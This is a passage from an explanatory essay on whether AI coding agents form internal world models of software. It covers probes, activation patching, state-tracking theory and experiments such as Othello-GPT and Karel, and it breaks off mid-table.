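# Do AI coding agents form internal models of the software they operate?

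## What would count as a world model of software?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can read and edit files, run commands and see the output. A programmer gives it a bug report or a feature request, and the agent works on it over dozens of steps, often without further instructions. Some of what agents do looks like foresight. For example, an agent may rename a function in one file and then update the other files that call it, before any test has failed. One possible explanation is that the language model has an internal picture of the program and the machine, and uses it to predict what an action will do before taking it. Researchers call such a picture a world model. They disagree about whether language models have one, partly because they use the term for different things and accept different evidence for it.

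### How a coding agent works

In *How coding agents work*, the developer Simon Willison describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary software that sits between the model and the computer. The model only continues text, which it receives as a sequence of tokens (integers that each stand for a word or part of one). The harness begins the text with instructions that list some tools, such as one that runs a terminal command. When the model writes a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text and has the model continue. A basic harness takes only a few dozen lines of code.

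The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole transcript each time, including all earlier commands and outputs. If the model has a record of which directory the agent is in, it must have derived that record from the transcript.

These language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long vector of numbers and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms it. Each layer adds its result to the vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. It is 2,048 numbers wide in the two medium-sized open-weight models studied in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the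 next token. All the intermediate numbers are called activations, and they are the place to look for any internal model of software.

The simplest case of software to model is a single running program. Its program state at any moment consists of the values of all its variables and the point it has reached in the code. For example, a loop might add up the list 3, 5, 2 in a variable called `total`. After the second pass, the current item is 5, `total` is 8, and execution is about to return to the top of the loop. The 8 doesn't appear in the source code, so a reader has to work it out. The program's execution trace is the full sequence of states it passes through on a given input.

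### A state and a rule for changing it

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. The modern definition keeps that thought and makes it exact. As *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts it, a world model consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function

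*T* : *S* × *A* → *P*(*S*),

which takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. Planning means applying *T* repeatedly to imagined actions before committing to a real one.

Computers rarely display their whole state, so the definition needs further distinctions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates the state from the observation, which is the part of the state that the agent sees. It also separates both from the policy, which is the rule that picks the next action given the task and the history so far. A world model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action. An agent could in principle choose actions well without being able to make usable predictions about their effects, although a theorem about general agents suggests that the two abilities are harder to separate than this distinction implies.

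As an example, an agent runs four shell commands. It starts in a directory called `project`, which contains two directories, `old` and `src`.

| Command | Working directory afterwards | Contents of `project` afterwards | Printed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir build` | `project` | `build`, `old`, `src` | nothing |
| `cd build` | `project/build` | `build`, `old`, `src` | nothing |
| `rm -r ../old` | `project/build` | `build`, `src` | nothing |
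| `ls ..` | `project/build` | `build`, `src` | `build src` |

The first three commands print nothing, so to predict the fourth output, an agent has to track its location and the contents of `project` from the commands alone. It also needs to know that `mkdir` creates a directory, `cd` changes the location, and `..` means the parent of the current directory. If the harness started a fresh shell in `project` for every command, `cd` would have no lasting effect. The same four lines would then delete a directory called `old` next to `project`, if there was one, and list the directory above `project`. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes web search, where the conversation history carries the state, from terminals and operating systems, which maintain their own state that changes with each action.

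An agent without a world model can still report what a directory contains by running `ls ..` and reading the output. Rodney Brooks (1990) based a research programme for mobile robots on this strategy in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, though the robot has to sense it often enough. The strategy probably suits coding agents even better than robots, since listing a directory takes very little time and compute. An agent's success at a task is therefore weak evidence of a world model, because the agent may simply have looked. But `rm -r` has no undo, so looking afterwards is too late to prevent a mistake. The agent can list the directory first to learn its current state, but it still has to predict how the deletion will change that state.

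The terms "implicit" and "explicit" world model are used in at least three ways. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, distinguish them by training. A language model picks up an implicit world model from general code, whereas an explicit one is trained for the purpose, such as CWM, an open-weight model from Meta's FAIR laboratory. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes them by use, and reserves "explicit" for a model that one can query directly for future states. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) distinguishes them by construction. It counts a hand-written simulator as explicit and a trained neural network as implicit, so CWM, which is explicit under the first definition, is implicit under this one.

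For coding agents, the training-based distinction is the useful one because the surprising claim is that a world model might arise as a by-product of general training. An implicit world model is one acquired through such training without an objective aimed at it, while an explicit world model is one that people train or write specifically to predict the next state of an environment. Zhu gives a reason to think the implicit kind could arise. Records of people working at a computer alternate between actions and results, so a model that learns to continue them practices both choosing actions and predicting their results. Zhu also points out that this does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long sequences.

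### What there is to model

Even with the definition fixed, "a world model of software" could refer to a model of four different things. The first and narrowest is a running program, where the state is the program state and executing a statement is the transition. The second is the structure of a codebase, such as which file defines a function, which files import it, and which class overrides which. This structure hardly changes between edits, but it is difficult to model because the agent only reads fragments of it. The third is the surrounding environment, meaning the terminal, browser or desktop, where much of the state is hidden and other processes can change it while the agent is doing something else. The fourth is the effect of the agent's own edits, where the action is a change to the code and the next state is a program that nobody has run yet. That program may fail to parse, fail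 its tests, or break something that used to work.

Bogomolov and Zharov's phrase "software world model" covers all of these and more, but a model that is good at one may not be good at another. It could trace the loop above correctly without knowing that a second file replaces the function containing it. It could also know how the files import one another and still be unable to predict how long the test suite will run.

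### What probes can show

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to judge whether a model represents software internally. They can show that a property of the software can be decoded from the model's activations, that those activations affect the model's output, or that the model correctly predicts the software's behaviour.

Decodability is the most common criterion in work on code. Researchers test for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector **h** from the residual stream and computes a weighted sum of its entries, **w** · **h** + *b*. They fit the weights **w** and the offset *b* on examples where they know the answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and then try the probe on examples it has not seen. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer from other information in **h**, while a weighted sum can do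 little more than read off what **h** already represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the method flourished in 2016–2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of information in activations. Researchers have worried ever since about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen program version that parses higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Accuracy would be misleading because one class is often much larger than the other. In one of Silva and colleagues' data sets, more than 92% of the labels were "parses", so a classifier that always answered "parses" would be over 92% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

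A standard check is to shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. If the retrained probe still scored above 0.5 on unseen tasks, the procedure itself would be producing the score. In Silva and colleagues' experiments, the score fell to 0.50, which passes the check. But passing doesn't show what information the original probe uses. If failing runs tend to be long, for example, a probe could predict failure from some trace of the transcript's length, and shuffling would destroy that correlation along with the one of interest. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites highly accurate probes that turned out to exploit the format of the task.

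Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose two further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the property directly from the input, and as emergent only if the property is not already contained in the output the network was trained to produce. Both conditions matter in the shell session. A probe that detects "the agent is in `build`" immediately after the words `cd build` may have detected only the words. A probe that recovers the contents of `project` after the third command, when no listing of them has appeared since the start, provides better evidence of a world model. Li and colleagues still require less than the definition above, since they ask that the network represent the current state but leave the effects of actions to future work.

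### What interventions add

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe finds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) even says that researchers should not call a property "encoded by the model" until they know the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations and observe the effects.

In activation patching, an experimenter replaces part of a model's activations in one run with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting, say, one layer's output with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. For the shell session,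 the first run could be the one in the table, and the second could delete `src` instead of `old`. If patching changes the second run's predicted listing from `build old` to `build src`, the patched activations carry the contents of the directory, or at least the name of what was deleted.

Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying them the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. A component can look dispensable merely because a backup takes over; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. The result also holds only for the kind of prompts used.

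Steering is a blunter intervention. Researchers add a direction to the activations or remove one while the model generates text, and check whether its behaviour shifts accordingly. Li and colleagues describe an early example from 2017, a small network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one.

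Probes and most steering experiments require the researcher to know which property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then to rebuild the original vector from that list. People inspect the inputs on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "unclosed bracket", though the name can be wrong. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that features selected for their link to reasoning often reflect particular words, and that an easily interpreted feature does not necessarily have any effect. Until someone tests an SAE feature by turning it off or up, it is evidence only that a property can be decoded from the activations.

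An experiment on a small image model shows how far decodability and causal influence can diverge. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) probed and patched the same activations in a 12-layer transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe on the positions showing objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet patching could flip the answer. Even activations that influenced the answer did not necessarily carry accurate content. Transplanting one object's activations from a three-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, and never to three. Patching alone can therefore show that an activation affects the output without showing what information it carries.

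### Why correct predictions are not enough

Testing whether a model predicts correctly is no substitute for examining its internals. Li and colleagues argue that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, yet hardly anyone would say that the table has a model of the game. Also, in the shell session, a predictor that always answers "nothing" is right about three outputs out of four.

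In the best-known demonstration, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' proposed turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. These results provide two of the three kinds of evidence for a world model. The researchers then compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The same sequences of turns can legally follow both routes, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The model trained on shortest routes did so for about 10% of the pairs. Replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%.

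A larger model trained on random walks did better, treating about half the pairs alike and handling detours far more reliably, which suggests that coherence comes in degrees and depends on the training data. Large language models of the time showed a similar gap on logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the same consistency test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, later found that a transformer could predict planetary orbits accurately but produced a nonsensical law of gravity when they trained it further to output forces. The rival explanation in all these cases is that the models learned what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules of thumb that work where the training data were dense and may not agree with one another.

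The consistency test also applies to the shell. Deleting `old` before creating `build` and moving into it leads to the same state as the session above, so a model that tracks the state should predict the same listing. A strong case for a world model would combine this test with a probe that recovers the directory's contents from the model's activations before anything prints them, and a patch to those activations that changes the predicted listing to match. Probing and patching require access to the activations, which outside researchers have for open-weight models but generally lack for closed frontier models. Most of the public evidence about the best-performing agents is therefore behavioural.

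## How can a transformer keep track of changing state?

The shell session in the example above changes state three times. A real agent session can run to hundreds of commands, and a loop in a program can update one variable a million times, but the transformer that reads the transcript has the same few dozen layers in every case. At each token position, a layer can only use what the previous layer computed at that position and earlier ones. If each update depends on the one before, and the model works through them one at a time, every update uses up a layer. A 30-layer model would run out of layers after about 30 updates.

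State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes step by step. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on a language model that mixes transformer and recurrent layers, writes the state after *n* actions as (*δₙ* ∘ … ∘ *δ₁*)(*x*), the result of starting from state *x* and applying the actions *δ₁* to *δₙ* in order. This is the transition function *T* from the definition of a world model, applied *n* times and without the probabilities.

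Some state is easy to track. If a program sets `x = 4` and later `x = 7`, the model only needs the latest assignment, which attention can fetch in one step. If the program adds 1 to a counter fifty times, the model can count the additions in any order. State is hard to track when the order of updates matters and no update makes the earlier ones irrelevant. In the standard test, the model reads a series of rearrangements of some objects and has to give their final order. Mathematicians call this permutation composition and write *S*₅ for the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects and *S*₃ for the six rearrangements of three.

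*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses this test because many other problems reduce to it. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes simulating any machine with finitely many states and evaluating nested true-or-false expressions. He represented "false" by the rearrangement that leaves every object in place, and "true" by one that moves all five round in a cycle. His method computes "A and B" by performing A's rearrangement, then B's, then undoing A's, then undoing B's. If either rearrangement leaves everything in place, the other is simply done and undone, so the objects end where they began. If both are suitably chosen cycles, the result is another five-object cycle, which again represents "true". The test uses five objects because with four or fewer,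 repeating these steps to build longer expressions eventually leaves everything in place whatever the inputs were.

### Combining updates in pairs

A transformer can process more than one update per layer because rearrangements are associative, meaning they can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. For example, *a₁a₂a₃a₄* equals (*a₁a₂*)(*a₃a₄*). The model can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Computer scientists call this an associative scan.

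Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE and someone makes eight swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 2, and 3 and 5.

| Round | Swaps covered | What they do to ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | BCADE |
| 1 | 3–4 | ABDEC |
| 1 | 5–6 | CEADB |
| 1 | 7–8 | BAEDC |
| 2 | 1–4 | BCDEA |
| 2 | 5–8 | ECBDA |
| 3 | 1–8 | ADCEB |

The entry for swaps 1–4 comes from applying the effect of swaps 3–4 to BCADE. That effect keeps the first two cups in place, moves the fourth and fifth forward one place, and puts the third last, which gives BCDEA. Entries in the same round don't depend on each other, so one layer can compute them all at once, and the final order takes three rounds instead of eight. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so a hundred swaps need seven rounds and a million need twenty.

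The entry CEADB describes what swaps 5 and 6 would do to any starting order, and the cups were never in that order themselves. A network that works this way uses its early layers to summarise changes, and the current state appears at a given position only once the summary there covers every change since the start. A probe for the current state could therefore fail at an early layer even though the model had already done much of the computation.

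### What trained models do

Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned small open-weight models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, mostly one with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They trained the models to predict, at every position, the order of the objects after all the rearrangements so far. Before looking inside the models, they worked out what results patching and probing should give if a model used each of several algorithms, including step-by-step simulation, a fully parallel method that needs only a constant number of layers, and the associative scan.

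For the patching test, they ran a model on a sequence and on a corrupted copy with a different first action. In the corrupted run, they replaced one layer's activations, from the first position up to a cut-off, with those from the original run. In a scan, information about the first action travels towards the end of the sequence in ever longer jumps, so the cut-off needed to restore the original answer should move exponentially further along with each layer. Under step-by-step simulation, it would move one position per layer. The test showed the exponential pattern. The share of states that the probes could decode also grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the models that relied on the scan alone, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with links spanning wider gaps in later layers.

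Other models added a shortcut based on parity. Every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, never both, and its parity is which of the two it takes. The parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many of its actions are odd, so the model can compute it in a few layers by counting them, regardless of order. The example above has eight swaps, an even number, so parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders before the model tracks any cup. The model then uses a scan to choose among the other 60.

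In the models with the shortcut, a probe could read the parity from early layers. Some early attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) also attended mainly to odd actions. The most selective head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the other models exceeded about 6%. Patching intermediate activations specifically produced answers with the wrong parity.

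Which mechanism a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the plain scan, while those starting from random weights tended to learn the parity version. Sometimes the order of the training examples determined which one a model learned. Training a model to predict parity first pushed it towards the parity version. Training it first on next-token prediction pushed it towards the plain scan if the symbols in the documents clustered by topic, but not if they were random. Models with the plain scan generally learned faster and handled longer sequences better. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong.

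These tests are better at ruling out algorithms than at confirming one. Li, Guo and Andreas treat the patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of a scan. They leave open whether models use the same mechanism for other kinds of state, let alone whether full-size models answer questions about ordinary code this way. But the results are evidence against the most literal kind of world model, a simulation that advances one step per layer.

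### What theory rules out

The number of layers the scan needs grows slowly with the length of the sequence. Theoretical results suggest that, under some assumptions, no method can work with a fixed number. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, which is larger than TC⁰ according to a standard but unproven conjecture. If the conjecture holds, no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements in a single pass.

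The bound applies only to arbitrarily many updates processed in a single pass. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) warns that the bound does not establish why models make mistakes on finite inputs. The small Pythia model has 12 layers, so a perfect scan that doubled its reach in each layer would cover 4,096 updates. The trained models were accurate up to roughly their training length of 100 and then got sharply worse, so limited depth probably did not cause the drop.

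A transformer with a fixed number of layers can track rearrangements of three objects (the group *S*₃), because it only needs to track the parity and a count modulo 3. In theory, a transformer could therefore use the fully parallel method, but Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that had learned it. How well an agent tracks state depends on what training actually produces, which can't be inferred from what a transformer could represent.

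### The same test written as code

In those experiments, the model received the correct order after every action as a training target. Ordinary text rarely states the result of every step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the task as a transcript of an interactive Python session, which is closer to what a language model reads. Commands shuffle the values of several variables, and an occasional `print` reveals some of them. The model trains by predicting the next token, so it gets feedback on whether it had the state right only when a value is printed. The prints never reveal the whole state, because a full listing would let the model ignore the earlier commands.

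The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open-weight transformer, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. When each command was a swap, accuracy fell rapidly as they spaced the prints out from every command to every fourth. When commands could be any rearrangement, the model did not learn the task. They then trained three kinds of model from scratch, each with 280 million parameters. The transformer failed again, and so did one of the two recurrent networks. The other recurrent network learned to track the variables in all five training runs, and could still track them in longer sessions with sparser prints than it had trained on.

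A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size, which it updates at every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the input. The two networks are versions of DeltaNet, and they differ in a single range of values. Each memory update has the form

*Hᵢ* = *A* *Hᵢ₋₁* + *B*, with *A* = *I* − *β* **k** **k**ᵀ,

where *H* is the memory, *B* is new information, and the network computes the unit vector **k** and the number *β* from the current token. Multiplying by *A* leaves everything perpendicular to **k** alone and scales the part along **k** by 1 − *β*. With *β* = 1 that part disappears, so the network can erase an old value and write a new one. With *β* = 2 it changes sign. Take a memory with two entries and **k** = (1, −1)/√2. With *β* = 2, *A* becomes the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two entries. The version that failed keeps *β* between 0 and 1, so it can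 erase but cannot swap in this way. The successful version allows values up to 2.

The trained network did use this ability. One head in layer 12 set *β* to about 2 almost all the time. Gradually restricting that head's *β* to the weaker network's range reduced accuracy considerably, whereas doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. This is causal evidence that the network's state tracking depends on that one head.

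The transformers in Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments succeeded, but they had a million sequences for training and analysis, with a target after every action. The models trained from scratch here had only 15,000 sessions with partial reveals. The theory allows either result at these lengths, so the difference probably comes from what transformers can learn from sparse feedback.

Real code is harder still, because the model often can't see what happened. After a line like `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, the best it can do is give two possible states equal probability until a `print` shows which is correct. Calls to outside services create the same uncertainty. Siems and colleagues show that even their successful network could struggle here. In their example, a program is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. A hidden event then moves half the probability to state 1, and a `print` rules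 state 1 out. A correct model would rescale the remaining probabilities back to ½ each. A linear update can't rescale, so the stored numbers fall to ¼, then ⅛, and after enough repetitions they are too small for the machine to represent. This analysis covers certain natural ways to store the probabilities, and the researchers did not test it on real programs.

### Four kinds of variable write

The results on *S*₅ would have little bearing on coding if most programs contained nothing as hard to track as a long series of swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, which correspond to ways of writing to a variable.

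| Kind of write | Example | What a reader has to do | Technical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | Find the assignment | r-trivial |
| Overwrite with a value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the latest assignment | Aperiodic |
| Update from itself | `x = x + 5` | Add up the changes since the last overwrite | Soluble |
| Move between variables | `x, y = y, x` | Follow each value from variable to variable | General finite |

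The levels are based on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. By this theorem, any system with finitely many states can be broken down into a cascade of basic parts, roughly as a whole number can be factored into primes. The parts are switches that record a value, counters that return to zero on reaching a prime number, and indivisible groups of rearrangements like the one behind the *S*₅ task. A problem's level depends on which parts it needs.

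What a transformer can track in theory depends on its arithmetic. Under the paper's model of arithmetic, a transformer with a fixed number of bits can only handle variables written once, if it must be correct for inputs of every length. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can handle everything up to and including self-updates, but nothing beyond that if the TC⁰ conjecture is true. Gated DeltaNet, a relative of the network in the Python test, can handle all four levels if it has the wider range of *β*.

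Each problem in StateBench, the paper's benchmark, starts as a sequence that mixes overwrites with swaps. The easier versions replace the swaps, so all four versions of a problem have the same numbers of variables and assignments. The number of assignments ranges from 8 to tens of thousands.

Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on 8 to 256 assignments, learned the first two levels at those lengths. On longer sequences, performance depended on how the model encoded token positions. One variant reached about ten times the training length before it deteriorated, while the other deteriorated immediately. Neither variant fully learned the hardest level, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three levels at every length tested, but it eventually failed on longer sequences at the hardest level, so theoretical capacity did not ensure that training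 would find a general solution.

Models without special training did worse. Two open-weight Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, one a transformer and the other a hybrid with recurrent layers, did well on variables written once but reached only about 90% when values could be overwritten. On the hardest level, they did no better than chance at any length. Wording also mattered a great deal. Some small models scored near-perfectly when the updates were about "magic numbers" but near chance when the same updates were about spreadsheet cells. A general method for tracking state should work whatever the variables are called, so this looks more like the bags of heuristics from the taxi and planet experiments.

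The paper also tested four closed frontier models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, accuracy fell as the sequences grew and reached chance level at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Even 10,000 tokens probably amounts to several hundred assignments, far more than most people could follow in their heads.

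How much this matters for ordinary programs depends on how often they need the harder kinds of tracking. The researchers took short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark and measured the share of steps at which a changed variable could alter the final output. In most functions, either hardly any steps mattered, as in the easy levels of StateBench, or nearly all did, as in the hard levels. Both easy and hard tracking therefore seem common in small functions, but the researchers leave open how often the harder kind arises elsewhere.

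### A circuit for looking up a type

Researchers have a fairly complete account of how a transformer handles the easiest kind of write. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left few enough connections to trace by hand. For a given task, the researchers froze as many components as they could at their average values while keeping performance good, then studied the rest. The remaining components were therefore sufficient for the task, and they were also necessary, because removing only them severely damaged performance.

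In one task the program begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and later mentions `current` again. The model has to choose whether `.add` or `+=` comes next, so it needs to know whether the variable is a set or a string. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In layer 4, an attention head copies the name `current` onto the token that holds the value, `set()` or `""`. This token's vector now carries both the value and the name of the variable it belongs to.
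2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 searches for an earlier token tagged with that name, finds the value, and copies the type to the current position, where the model reads off the answer.

Gao and colleagues believe the circuit works this way, but they call it only partly interpretable. In the hierarchy, the task is a write-once problem because the examples differ only in the variable's initial value. Their account doesn't cover what the model would do after a second assignment.

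Another of their circuits tracks the nesting depth of lists, which does change as the text proceeds. It detects each opening bracket and averages the detections over all the preceding text, which gives a higher number inside nested lists. Because this average falls as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that in a long enough nested list the model would close one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The circuit approximates a counter that works at typical lengths but fails on long lists. It is unknown whether much larger models rely on such circuits. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the method has so far been applied only to small models and simple tasks.

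### Writing the state down

All the limits above apply to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, and each result it writes down becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as carrying state from deep layers back to shallow ones. For the eight swaps, the model would write BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. Each line depends only on the previous line and one new swap, however long the sequence is. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), discussing earlier theory, says the model can use its input window for storage.

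A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps needs very little depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a single-layer transformer can learn to compose rearrangements this way, and that ordinary gradient-based training will find the solution. This covers the *S*₅ problem, which no fixed number of layers can solve without written steps if the TC⁰ conjecture holds. The written method needs one line per update, so eight swaps take eight lines, compared with three rounds for the scan, and a million updates would take a million lines. An error in any line also carries over into the following ones, unless a later overwrite happens to erase it. The frontier models that fell to chance on StateBench were reasoning models, so being able to write out steps does not by itself solve the problem at those lengths.

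A coding agent can avoid most of the work of tracking state by checking it instead, which is the strategy Brooks used for robots. A `print` statement shows a variable's value after any number of updates, and the model only has to find that value in the transcript. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* similarly argues that transformers in general succeed because they can often turn state tracking into retrieval by looking back over their input. Attention is good at retrieval, as in the circuit for variable types.

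*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* builds a similar division of labour into the model itself. It is based on the observation that language models usually read a single event correctly but make mistakes when combining many, so it leaves the reading to the language model and adds an "exact-state layer" to combine the events. An agent that runs a program instead of tracing it divides the work in the same way, with the Python interpreter doing the combining. The small Qwen model did best when a `print` followed every command, and an agent can add prints wherever it expects to lose track, so that the model only has to follow the updates between one output and the next.

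## Does a model trained only on program text learn what programs do?

In the state-tracking experiments, the training text showed at least some of the states, either after every action or through an occasional `print`. But most code in a language model's training data comes with no record of what it did when run. A sceptic can therefore argue that training on code teaches only surface statistics, meaning correlations between pieces of text that don't reflect the process behind them. On this view, a model writes `count += 1` inside a loop because that text often appears there, and nothing in its activations corresponds to the value of `count`.

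Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential version of this argument in 2020. They allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) turned the sceptical view into the testable hypothesis that a language model of code trained only on next-token prediction does not model the meaning of the programming language. They defined a program's meaning as all its execution traces, so probes can test the hypothesis by looking for program states.

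### The board inside Othello-GPT

An experiment with the board game Othello had already weakened the sceptical view. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and turn it over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the figure was still 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

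A small neural network, used as a probe, could tell from the model's activations whether a square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and let the model continue. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 if the edit had no effect. The edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the model was probably not just recalling similar games.

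Linear probes had error rates above 20%, suggesting that the more powerful probe might be computing part of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the model codes a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, labels that swap after every move. The earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding one of its directions to the activations changed the model's moves as reliably as the earlier edits had. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found similar board features in seven language models.

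The model's internal board doesn't explain everything it does, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the model's late moves, so it seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

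### A robot that nobody watches

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program, but not the states in between.

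They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on these texts. To test it, they gave it five new pairs of starting and final grids at a time and had it write one program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs worked for all five pairs.

The model went through three phases during training. In the first half, its output was repetitive, and only about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` instructions in a row. In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy reached only 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed roughly constant while accuracy rose to over 90%. Jin and Rinard argue that better imitation of the surface text can't fully account for this late rise.

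The researchers looked for the missing states by recording the model's activations as it wrote each instruction and averaging them over the layers. They trained probes to read from these averages the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The scores below are geometric means of the three accuracies, in per cent.

| Probe | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
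|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Naive baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

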